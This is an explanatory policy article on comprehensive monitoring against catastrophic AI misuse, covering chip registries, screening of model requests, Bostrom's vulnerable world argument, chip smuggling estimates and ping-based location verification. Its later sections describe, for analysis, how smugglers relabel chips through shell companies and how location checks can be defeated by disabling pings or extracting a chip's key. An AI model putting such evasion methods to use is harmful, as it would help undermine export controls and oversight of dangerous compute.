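# Comprehensive monitoring as a tool for preventing catastrophic AI misuse

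## What is comprehensive monitoring, and what is it meant to prevent?

Comprehensive monitoring is meant to cover every relevant actor or activity, not only those already under suspicion. Forms discussed in debates about AI include a register of all advanced AI chips, automatic screening of what every user asks a model to do, scrutiny of all payments, and, at the extreme, continuous observation of people themselves. The aim is to detect a project that could cause mass death or comparable damage while there is still time to stop it. Targeted monitoring covers only particular suspects, organisations, materials or facilities. Examples include a wiretap on a named person and inspections at laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens.

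The line between bulk and targeted collection is blurry. A 2014 US presidential directive on signals intelligence (the interception of communications) defined collection as "bulk" when it uses no "discriminant", such as a name or a search term. A committee of the US National Academies (2015) pointed out that, under this definition, a search for everything connected with "Syria" counts as targeted even though it collects data on vast numbers of people of no intelligence value, while an unfiltered tap on a line that carries one person's traffic counts as bulk. The committee preferred to call collection bulk if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets. It conceded that "significant" is imprecise and that this test places collection on a continuum from targeted to bulk.

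That test applies fairly well to AI, provided one also asks whom or what the monitoring is meant to cover. A rule that every large data centre must report what its chips are doing is comprehensive for large data centres, though most people would never notice it. A rule that every chatbot conversation must pass through a filter affects everyone who uses a chatbot, and it is just as comprehensive if a company keeps the data. *Surveillance by intelligence services* reprints a 2016 passage in which David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, says that a power can be a bulk power whether the government or a private company stores the data.

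The main technical reason for broad monitoring is that it keeps records of people who are not yet suspects. If an unknown person becomes a suspect today, investigators can look at last year's messages only if somebody kept them. The National Academies committee concluded that no software technique can fully replace bulk collection for this purpose, but it left open whether the information is worth the loss of privacy.

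*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a broader reason for comprehensive monitoring, which is that some future technology might let almost anyone kill millions with readily available materials. Bostrom argues that a general defence against every such invention would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a camera. He grants that targeted measures, such as background checks on staff in some biology laboratories, give partial protection against a limited set of threats. Another example is having a few closely watched companies sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines.

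### Building a dangerous model and using one

Monitoring proposals address two dangers, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about the other. The first is that someone develops a model capable of catastrophic harm. The second is that someone uses an existing model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack computer systems on which many lives depend.

Training creates or changes an AI model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's numerical parameters, or "weights", to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for example when a person asks a chatbot a question. Both need compute, the computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips, but training needs far more. Its first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International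 AI Safety Report*. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the fraction of the chips' capacity that does useful work. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of capacity, perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the run or an outright ban.

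Barnett's own plan is one of the stricter ones. Governments would prohibit training above a threshold, move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory so that they go only to those data centres. People could keep using today's models. Barnett would stop dangerous models before they are trained because they are so hard to eliminate afterwards. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

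Misuse of existing models is the more immediate worry for developers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from a research centre on AI governance, concentrates on non-state actors and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names nearly the same domains and adds autonomous behaviour by AI systems themselves. The concern has already changed how companies release models: Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of them added safeguards because testing could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. (That is weaker than showing that a model does help. It is also about models that are by now well behind the best.)

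Open-weight releases and further training blur the line between building a model and using it. A developer may release a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run without the developer seeing the use. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model a little further for a new purpose, with a small fraction of the original computation. This is presumably why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and such later modification as separate government capacities. A state could be good at restricting training but unable to restrict inference or later modification.

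### What there is to watch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easily copied, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply and an inspector can count. Large clusters of chips also use a lot of electricity, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Chip makers, cloud companies, data-centre operators and power suppliers hold the relevant records.

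Monitoring computing resources can provide a very early sign that someone is building a dangerous model, starting when they order the chips or connect the power and continuing through weeks or months of training. It may provide no sign that someone is misusing a finished model, since this can take only a few chips, and their use looks like any other small-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from this kind of monitoring, partly to protect privacy, and they accept that some dangerous small-scale uses will need other remedies.

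When an AI model runs on the servers of its developer or a hosting company, that company can see the requests, the answers and the account behind them. Signs of a plot could appear while it is under way, when the plotter asks for help choosing a method, finding materials or working out why an experiment failed. Companies can add know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require them to establish who a customer is and assess the risk the customer poses. Banks have long done this, and cloud providers could do it for anyone renting large amounts of compute. Without such checks, a company may be able to close an account but not know who opened it.

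Students, doctors and security engineers ask many of the same questions as people planning attacks, and vastly outnumber them, so even an accurate filter may flag mostly innocent people. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no company has a record of their requests.

Banks and payment companies know who paid whom, how much and when. Their records can provide signs of a plot once the people behind it start buying chips, cloud time, laboratory equipment or chemicals. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard to spend without leaving records. But a small group misusing an existing model may spend no more than a hobbyist does. Cash purchases leave no bank record of what the buyer bought, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records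 that would otherwise help to trace them.

One kind of monitoring covers **people's physical and digital activity**. Phone companies, message services, search engines and data brokers, which compile and sell personal information, hold most of the digital records. Cameras and police records cover some of the physical activity. This kind of monitoring appeals to people who fear the worst cases because, in principle, it could detect a plot at any point from the plotters' first conversation to their journey to the target. It is also by far the most intrusive kind, and much of it works only from a known starting point. For example, a standard method called contact chaining starts with a suspect and traces their contacts, then those people's contacts, so it can't be used without a suspect.

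The activities worth monitoring depend on the type of attack. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain organisms or DNA and then do physical work with them, which gives investigators several chances to detect the plot after an AI model has helped. A cyberattack needs no such materials, and almost all the activity that might reveal it passes through models, networks and rented servers, possibly within hours.

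### The four links

A signal by itself prevents nothing. For monitoring to stop an attempt, four things have to go right:

1. *Coverage*: the monitoring reaches the place where the plot is happening.
2. *Detection*: something in the data raises an alarm.
3. *Correct judgement*: whoever looks at the alarm concludes that the threat is real.
4. *Timely intervention*: somebody with the power to stop the plot does so before it succeeds.

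For any surveillance scheme, Bostrom asks how long the destructive act takes to carry out, how observable its steps are, and whether anyone can distinguish those steps from behaviour that society does not want to prohibit.

People who guard nuclear sites have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (John Matter, 2007), a training text from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines the effectiveness of a site's protection as the probability that guards interrupt the intruders, multiplied by the probability that the guards then win. An alarm counts towards interruption only if it comes early enough. Past what Matter calls the critical detection point on the intruders' route, the guards need longer to arrive than the intruders need to finish, so even a perfect sensor there can't help the guards arrive in time. The International Atomic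 Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) adds that detection is complete only when someone has assessed the cause of the alarm.

With four links the calculation is:

P(prevented) = P(covered) × P(detected, if covered) × P(judged correctly, if detected) × P(stopped in time, if judged correctly)

If each of the four links works 90 per cent of the time, the scheme prevents about 66 per cent of attempts (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). The 90 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured these figures for AI misuse, and it may be too high for several of the links. To prevent 99 per cent of attempts, four equal links would each have to work about 99.75 per cent of the time. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the chance of stopping every attempt matters a great deal. When ten groups try independently against the 66 per cent scheme, that chance is about 1.5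 per cent.

More comprehensive monitoring mainly improves the first link. Raising coverage from 90 to 100 per cent, with the rest unchanged, lifts the total only from 66 to 73 per cent. It could even lower the total if the extra data produces so many alarms that analysts' judgement suffers. Averages also overstate how well a scheme works against a careful plotter, who looks for the gap. Matter therefore rates a whole site by its weakest route. For AI, an obvious place to look is whatever the rules exempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers excluding small clusters of chips from monitoring because they cannot carry out a large training run alone, but acknowledges that developers are getting better at joining small clusters together.

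The last link can fail even when the others hold. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, nippon.com's review of a 2025 book by Kakimi Takashi, describes what police had learned beforehand. Kakimi headed the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency at the time and based his book on the agency's records. In early August 1994, after an earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto, police learned that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. In late September, the agency heard of a complaint about fumes that had killed vegetation near an Aum facility. It ordered soil samples on 7 October, and its laboratory found sarin residue in them on 16 November, four months before the subway attack.

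The attack was still 124 days away, but the police feared for their officers' lives in a raid and needed protective clothing from the military. The investigators they most wanted also had no jurisdiction, because the cult had committed no known crime in Tokyo. The police eventually scheduled the raid for 22 March. Aum attacked two days earlier, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to nippon.com. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, and states that the cult's leader ordered the attack to prevent an impending raid. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so the cult may have been tipped off. The police had found all this through ordinary targeted investigation. Watching more people would not have sped up the raid, and the prospect of the raid seems to have triggered the attack.

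Separate layers of protection can make up for some of these losses. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how AI developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring, so that a single failure does less damage. Two independent schemes that each stop 66 per cent of attempts would together stop about 88 per cent. Real layers are seldom independent, though, because the same caution can defeat more than one of them. A careful plotter who runs an open-weight model at home and pays in cash has evaded two.

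Deterrence can prevent further attacks, since some people will never try if they expect to fail or go to prison. If half of would-be attackers gave up for that reason and the scheme stopped 66 per cent of the rest, about 83 per cent of potential attacks would be prevented. Bostrom doubts that deterrence helps in the worst cases, because a few people would accept certain capture or death to cause mass destruction, and with powerful enough technology a few people could cause it. Measurement is unlikely to settle how much deterrence helps. The IAEA warns that if no adversary has challenged a site's defences, that does not prove the defences deterred anyone.

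## Why do some argue that only near-total surveillance would be enough?

Ordinary policing can tolerate the few people whom no punishment deters, because each of them can do only limited damage. Bostrom's argument about near-total surveillance rests on the possibility that technology will remove that limit. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

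Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Technological development will continue.
2. If it continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the **vulnerable world hypothesis**.
3. Individuals or small groups will be able to use some of those capabilities.
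4. A few people will use them, whatever the cost to themselves.
5. Deterrence, secrecy and control of materials can't reliably stop all of those people.
6. So the only general protection is for states to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. Both world wars and the Spanish flu combined killed less than half that share of humanity.

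The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and Bostrom defines it by three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No reliable mechanism exists for making states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people and governments have a wide range of motives, which include, at the far end, those of an "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. (The "semi" matters. Well-run states enforce most of their laws, but they still have murders.)

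Near-total surveillance matters mainly for the kind of black ball that Bostrom calls a **Type-1 vulnerability**, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Watching citizens does little about most of the other kinds, which could include a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, small harms by billions of people that add up to ruin, or an experiment that goes wrong without anyone intending harm.

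### Easy nukes and one person in a million

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. With the easier method, no single person could destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city.

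A more destructive weapon can cause a catastrophe even if it is harder to make, because fewer groups have to succeed. If five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who want to cause mass destruction and whom no threat can deter. He gives no data for this. In a world of about 8 billion people, one in a million is about 8,000 people. To kill 1.2 billion people between them, each would have to kill 150,000, which someone with a nuclear weapon near a large city could easily do.

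The surveillance would have to be nearly total because a system that covered 95 per cent of humanity would still leave about 400 of the 8,000 unwatched, and one of them would be enough to release a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom therefore holds that even one state without the necessary controls would be unacceptable in the pathogen case, and he compares a state that refused them on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He pairs surveillance with strong global governance to make every government take part.

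### Why milder remedies are not general solutions

Secrecy fails because discoveries spread and other people rediscover them independently. In reality, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, asked colleagues not to publish. In the imagined history, he would persuade few of them without explaining the danger, but explaining it would spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would hardly help, because many dismissed physicists would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out.

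Controlling materials works well for uranium, but not for glass, metal, batteries or anything else that is already widely available when somebody discovers a dangerous use for it. Deterrence does not stop people who are willing to be captured or die.

Another approach is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reasoning is that nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, which might be one, ten, or thousands. If the required number is about equally likely to fall in any of four tenfold ranges, halving the number of willing attackers covers only about 0.3 of one range (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). That lowers the risk by about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent.

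Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. But in some cases destruction may always be easier than defence, and delay can't solve that.

All of these measures would help against some threats, but he claims that none would work against everything that might come out of the urn.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

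The device that everyone wears in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon is a "freedom tag", which hangs around the neck and has microphones as well as cameras pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, it can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and other software and people watch the officers for abuse. (The Orwellian names are deliberate.)

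Such a system would also get around encryption, because it would see what people type and what appears on their screens. It would be less useful against software that keeps running after its owner leaves the keyboard. This gap matters for AI misuse, and Bostrom's vignette, which is about what people do with their hands, does not address it.

The cost estimate is conditional. *If* the cost falls to around 140 dollars per person per year, Bostrom writes, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not break the 140 dollars down. The arithmetic holds only if world GDP exceeds 14,000 dollars a head, so it depends on the year and on the kind of GDP:

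| World GDP (round figures) | Per head | 140 dollars as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | about $11,400 | about 1.2% |
| 2019, purchasing power | about $17,500 | about 0.8% |
| 2025, market exchange rates | a little over $14,000 | just under 1% |

When the paper came out, the claim was therefore true if GDP is measured at purchasing power, and slightly false at market rates. Purchasing-power GDP adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. This adjustment suits the wages of local officers, but it overstates poor countries' ability to buy cameras, chips and data storage, which sell at world prices. Some countries would also struggle to pay, which the average doesn't show. In a country with a GDP of 1,000 dollars a head, 140 dollars is 14 per cent of GDP.

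Whether the 140-dollar figure is roughly right matters more than any of this, and that depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose each wearer sets off one alarm a month and an officer needs five minutes to review it. The world would then need about 4.4 million officers, each working 1,800 hours a year. At an assumed 20,000 dollars per officer, they would cost about 90 billion dollars, a small part of the total budget of 1.1 trillion. One alarm a day would require about 135 million officers and 2.7 trillion dollars, more than twice the whole budget. The software would therefore have to raise very few false alarms.

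Bostrom adds that at 140 dollars the system would plausibly save money overall if it worked as advertised, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

Parts of the technology are already in use. Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the means for observation on an industrial scale are widespread. He imagines US agencies identifying protesters behind anonymous accounts by matching the accounts against legally bought bulk data. That kind of surveillance relies on the records people leave behind, but someone mixing chemicals in a kitchen may leave none, which is why Bostrom's version needs the camera.

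### Building it early and leaving it off

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a black ball to appear before building the system, they may not have enough time, even though they would then have public support that they would never get today. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments could have only days or hours of warning, while a reliable worldwide system would take many years to build. He points out that the superpowers lived with an obvious nuclear threat for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament.

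Bostrom suggests that states could in theory develop the surveillance capacity in advance and keep it on standby, using little of it until an emergency. He concedes that this carries some of the same dangers as using it fully. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might follow that rule scrupulously for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could misuse them. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he proposes designing the system to run only when several independent parties give permission.

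A standby system would also be unlikely to work properly on its first day if nobody had run it at full scale. Bostrom himself notes that some design flaws might show up only after a period of normal operation. To make the system dependable, governments would have to test it on real people, probably so often that it would hardly be on standby.

### What the paper leaves open

Readers often take this argument as a recommendation. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell on Bostrom's April 2019 TED talk, says that he argued in favour of mass surveillance. In the same article, Bostrom says that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that surveillance and global governance have "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

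The paper supports his account. He calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says that surveillance and global governance would protect against many vulnerabilities, and that this is a considerable reason to favour them, with a strength roughly in proportion to the probability of the hypothesis. He doesn't judge the overall balance, and he says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them already well known. The misreading is still understandable, because the policy summary on the first page states the need for worldwide surveillance without qualification, and a hurried reader might not read further.

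Bostrom does not think the emergency has arrived, either. In a later interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, online by February 2026, he says that AI and biotechnology are "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation.

### Objections to the premises

*Few people want mass destruction.* Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or a change of government, and a state can sometimes bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and perhaps less competent. People can already do terrible things, yet catastrophes on this scale have not happened. Either they are harder to cause than they look, the people who want them are bad at causing them, or existing precautions work better than critics suppose.

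This counts against the figure of one in a million, which had no evidence behind it, but it weakens the argument less. If the true figure is one in 100 million, there are still about 80 such people, and one is enough to release a pathogen. Competence also matters less, since a Type-1 technology is by definition easy to use. And some organised groups have tried. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

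*The hypothesis may be false.* In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in a world governed as ours is. He points out that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because they concern all possible future technologies and the danger of one technology depends on the others around it (fire is less of a threat to a city with fire engines). People therefore rely on intuitions from their own fields, and economists will have different intuitions from physicists.

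Nielsen takes the vulnerable world seriously, mainly because nature has surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War and an expert in explosives, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire and no reason to fear it until they learned enough chemistry to start one, which might then burn across the planet, though he has not done the detailed calculations. Such examples show that a black ball is conceivable but not how likely one is, and by Bostrom's own account the strength of the case depends on that likelihood.

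In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković raises a different kind of objection. He argues that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random, like drawing balls from an urn, and then looks for ways to cope with the results. As an addition to Bostrom's proposals, Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies and their dependencies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people can identify the dangerous ones (the black balls) in advance and avoid developing them. The idea is attractive, but nobody has such a map, and a good one might also help anyone looking for dangerous technologies.

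*Defensive technology may suffice.* Better vaccines, protective equipment or changes to the human immune system could protect people from an engineered pathogen without surveillance. Some optimists conclude that the world should invent faster. Suppose that every dangerous technology has an antidote and that inventions arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the danger comes before its antidote half the time. If ten inventions arrive in two batches of five, the danger comes in an earlier batch than its antidote only about 28 per cent of the time, because the two often arrive together.

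An antidote protects people only once it reaches them. An attacker needs to use a pathogen only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people before the attack. Another reply is that, by definition, a technology isn't a black ball if defences would arrive in time under ordinary government. That is correct, but it makes surveillance necessary in the worst cases by stipulation and leaves open whether any real technology is such a case.

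### Objections to the inference

Someone could accept every premise about technology and human motives and still reject the conclusion. One reason is that surveillance may not be reliable enough for the worst cases, which seem to need it most. Suppose 8,000 people each try once to release a pathogen that could kill billions. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. A system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would let 80 through. If the attempts involved city-destroying bombs instead, 80 successes would be horrific but might fall short of devastation as Bostrom defines it, whereas a single release of the pathogen could be enough to cause it.

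Another reason is that a general solution may be the wrong goal, since several partial measures could together remove much of the risk at far lower cost, even if each has gaps. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with such measures, including tracking laboratory equipment and checking the customers of biotech suppliers, though he warns that the protection might be temporary. Nielsen suspects there are solutions other than Bostrom's but does not name them. He also asks about narrower designs, specifically whether people could create "provably beneficial surveillance" with strong guarantees of liberty built in.

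The most serious objection is that **surveillance adds a catastrophic risk of its own**. Governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, often of their own citizens. Whoever controlled a system that could stop any plot could also use it to stop any protest, which would help them stay in power, perhaps permanently. The system would also attract the people it is meant to catch, since working inside it would be the best way to avoid detection. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had followers in the Tokyo police. Governments that trusted the system might also neglect vaccines and other defences, so a single failure would do more harm.

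Ćirković adds that oppression could create more would-be destroyers, and claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. The effect might also be modest by Bostrom's arithmetic, because if halving the number of such people cuts the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much.

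Bostrom accepts that the danger of tyranny is real and gives two replies. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so might lower the risk of totalitarianism overall. And even if it raised that risk, the protection might be worth it. That depends on how much risk the system removes and how much it adds. Suppose the chance of a Type-1 catastrophe this century is 10 per cent and the system would prevent half of such catastrophes, removing five percentage points of risk. If it also adds more than five points of risk of an equally bad tyranny, building it would leave the world worse off. These numbers are invented, and nobody can supply real ones. But the reliability problem reduces the protection the system would give, and the absence of any tested safeguard makes it hard to argue that the added risk of tyranny is small.

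## Can authorities find out where the AI chips are?

Tracking AI chips is far less intrusive than putting a camera on everyone, because companies own nearly all the advanced ones. It also looks easier, because the American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and those used for frontier training are usually concentrated at one or a few sites.

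Yet the United States, which has restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022, often can't say where they go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of export controls, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

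Most of the evidence on finding chips comes from these export controls. Their aim is narrower than preventing catastrophe, which would require knowing about every large stock of chips, including those in the United States.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip registry is a list of every advanced chip with its owner and address. The United States has none yet. A useful one would have to follow each chip through about six steps:

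1. *Fabrication.* The factory reports how many working chips came out of each production run. Each chip gets a serial number and a secret cryptographic key, with which it can later prove its identity.
2. *Assembly.* A server manufacturer mounts the chips, often eight to a machine, and records which chips went into which server.
3. *Sale and export.* The seller checks who the buyer is, obtains a licence if the destination requires one, and enters the delivery address.
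4. *Installation.* The data-centre operator confirms that the chips arrived. From then on, an inspector can go and look.
5. *Resale.* Both parties report the transfer, as they would with a car, and the old owner stays responsible until the new one confirms.
6. *Disposal.* Somebody witnesses the destruction of dead chips. Without a witness, "scrapped" is a convenient entry for a chip that the owner has quietly sold.

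The other records are useful because authorities can check their total against the number of chips the factories made. Suppose factories made a million chips, and the registry shows 940,000 installed, 30,000 in warehouses or in transit, and 10,000 destroyed. Then 20,000 are missing, and investigators know their serial numbers and who last signed for them.

Chip companies used to track chips in person. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched over a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it would be hard to do for millions of chips. A registry relies on declarations instead, so it depends on the honesty of the people making them.

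Sales are the weak point. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The importer's registry entry for such a chip would be accurate when it was made, but later there would be nobody left to question.

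A registry run by the United States and its allies would also miss chips that Chinese companies such as Huawei design and make at home. This gap matters for preventing a catastrophe, though not for keeping American chips out of China. It will grow as Chinese production grows, unless China takes part.

### How many chips go missing

By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to Tavenner, the chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

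Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are uncertain. US indictments and investigative journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have used those reports to build statistical models that estimate the total. But nobody can observe the share of smuggling that stays hidden, and Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether that share is 50 or 90 per cent. The true total is twice the detected amount in the first case and ten times in the second.

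The cases that outsiders can document are tiny by comparison. C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company filings. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, reports three routes:

- **Universities.** Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for 1.7 million dollars between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came bundled inside much larger contracts and through companies without credentials.
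- **Transshipment.** Fifty shipments, worth about 13.4 million dollars, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **Unclear ownership.** Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported 4.6 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found a web of owners who may have ties to China. (The 4.6 billion is the company's total imports, and C4ADS does not claim that all of it was smuggled.)

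The universities paid about 30,000 dollars a chip. At that price, the fifty shipments would have contained about 440 chips, bringing the total for the first two routes to about 500, or 0.1 per cent of the 450,000. Kondi writes that the findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, since C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. Public records are evidently more useful for learning how chips are smuggled than for estimating how many.

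The existence of the smuggling trade is no longer in dispute. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

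US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method works while the goods are moving, but only for shipments that someone already suspects.

### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification checks a registry entry against physics. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

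maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who suspects that a smuggler is using such a link should increase the radius to about 1,500 km.

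| Round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is not in China. Ruling out China is harder with a server in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, because the chip would have to respond within about a millisecond.

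Cable detours, network congestion and the time the chip needs to compose its reply can all make it look farther away than it is, but never closer. The server can correct for much of this by pinging repeatedly and keeping the fastest reply. Because no one can make a reply travel faster than light, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates the method as much harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that owners can route pings through proxy networks or disable them. He seems wrong about proxies, since a proxy only lengthens the journey and can't make a chip in Shenzhen pass for one in Malaysia, but he is right that owners can disable the pings.

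A good reply proves only that something holding the chip's key was within the radius at that moment. A spy agency that extracted the key could put it in a small computer in Kuala Lumpur and run the chip in China. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a report in Tech Times. That accuracy requires a nearby server and a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. Even then, the method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and it doesn't show who is using the chip.

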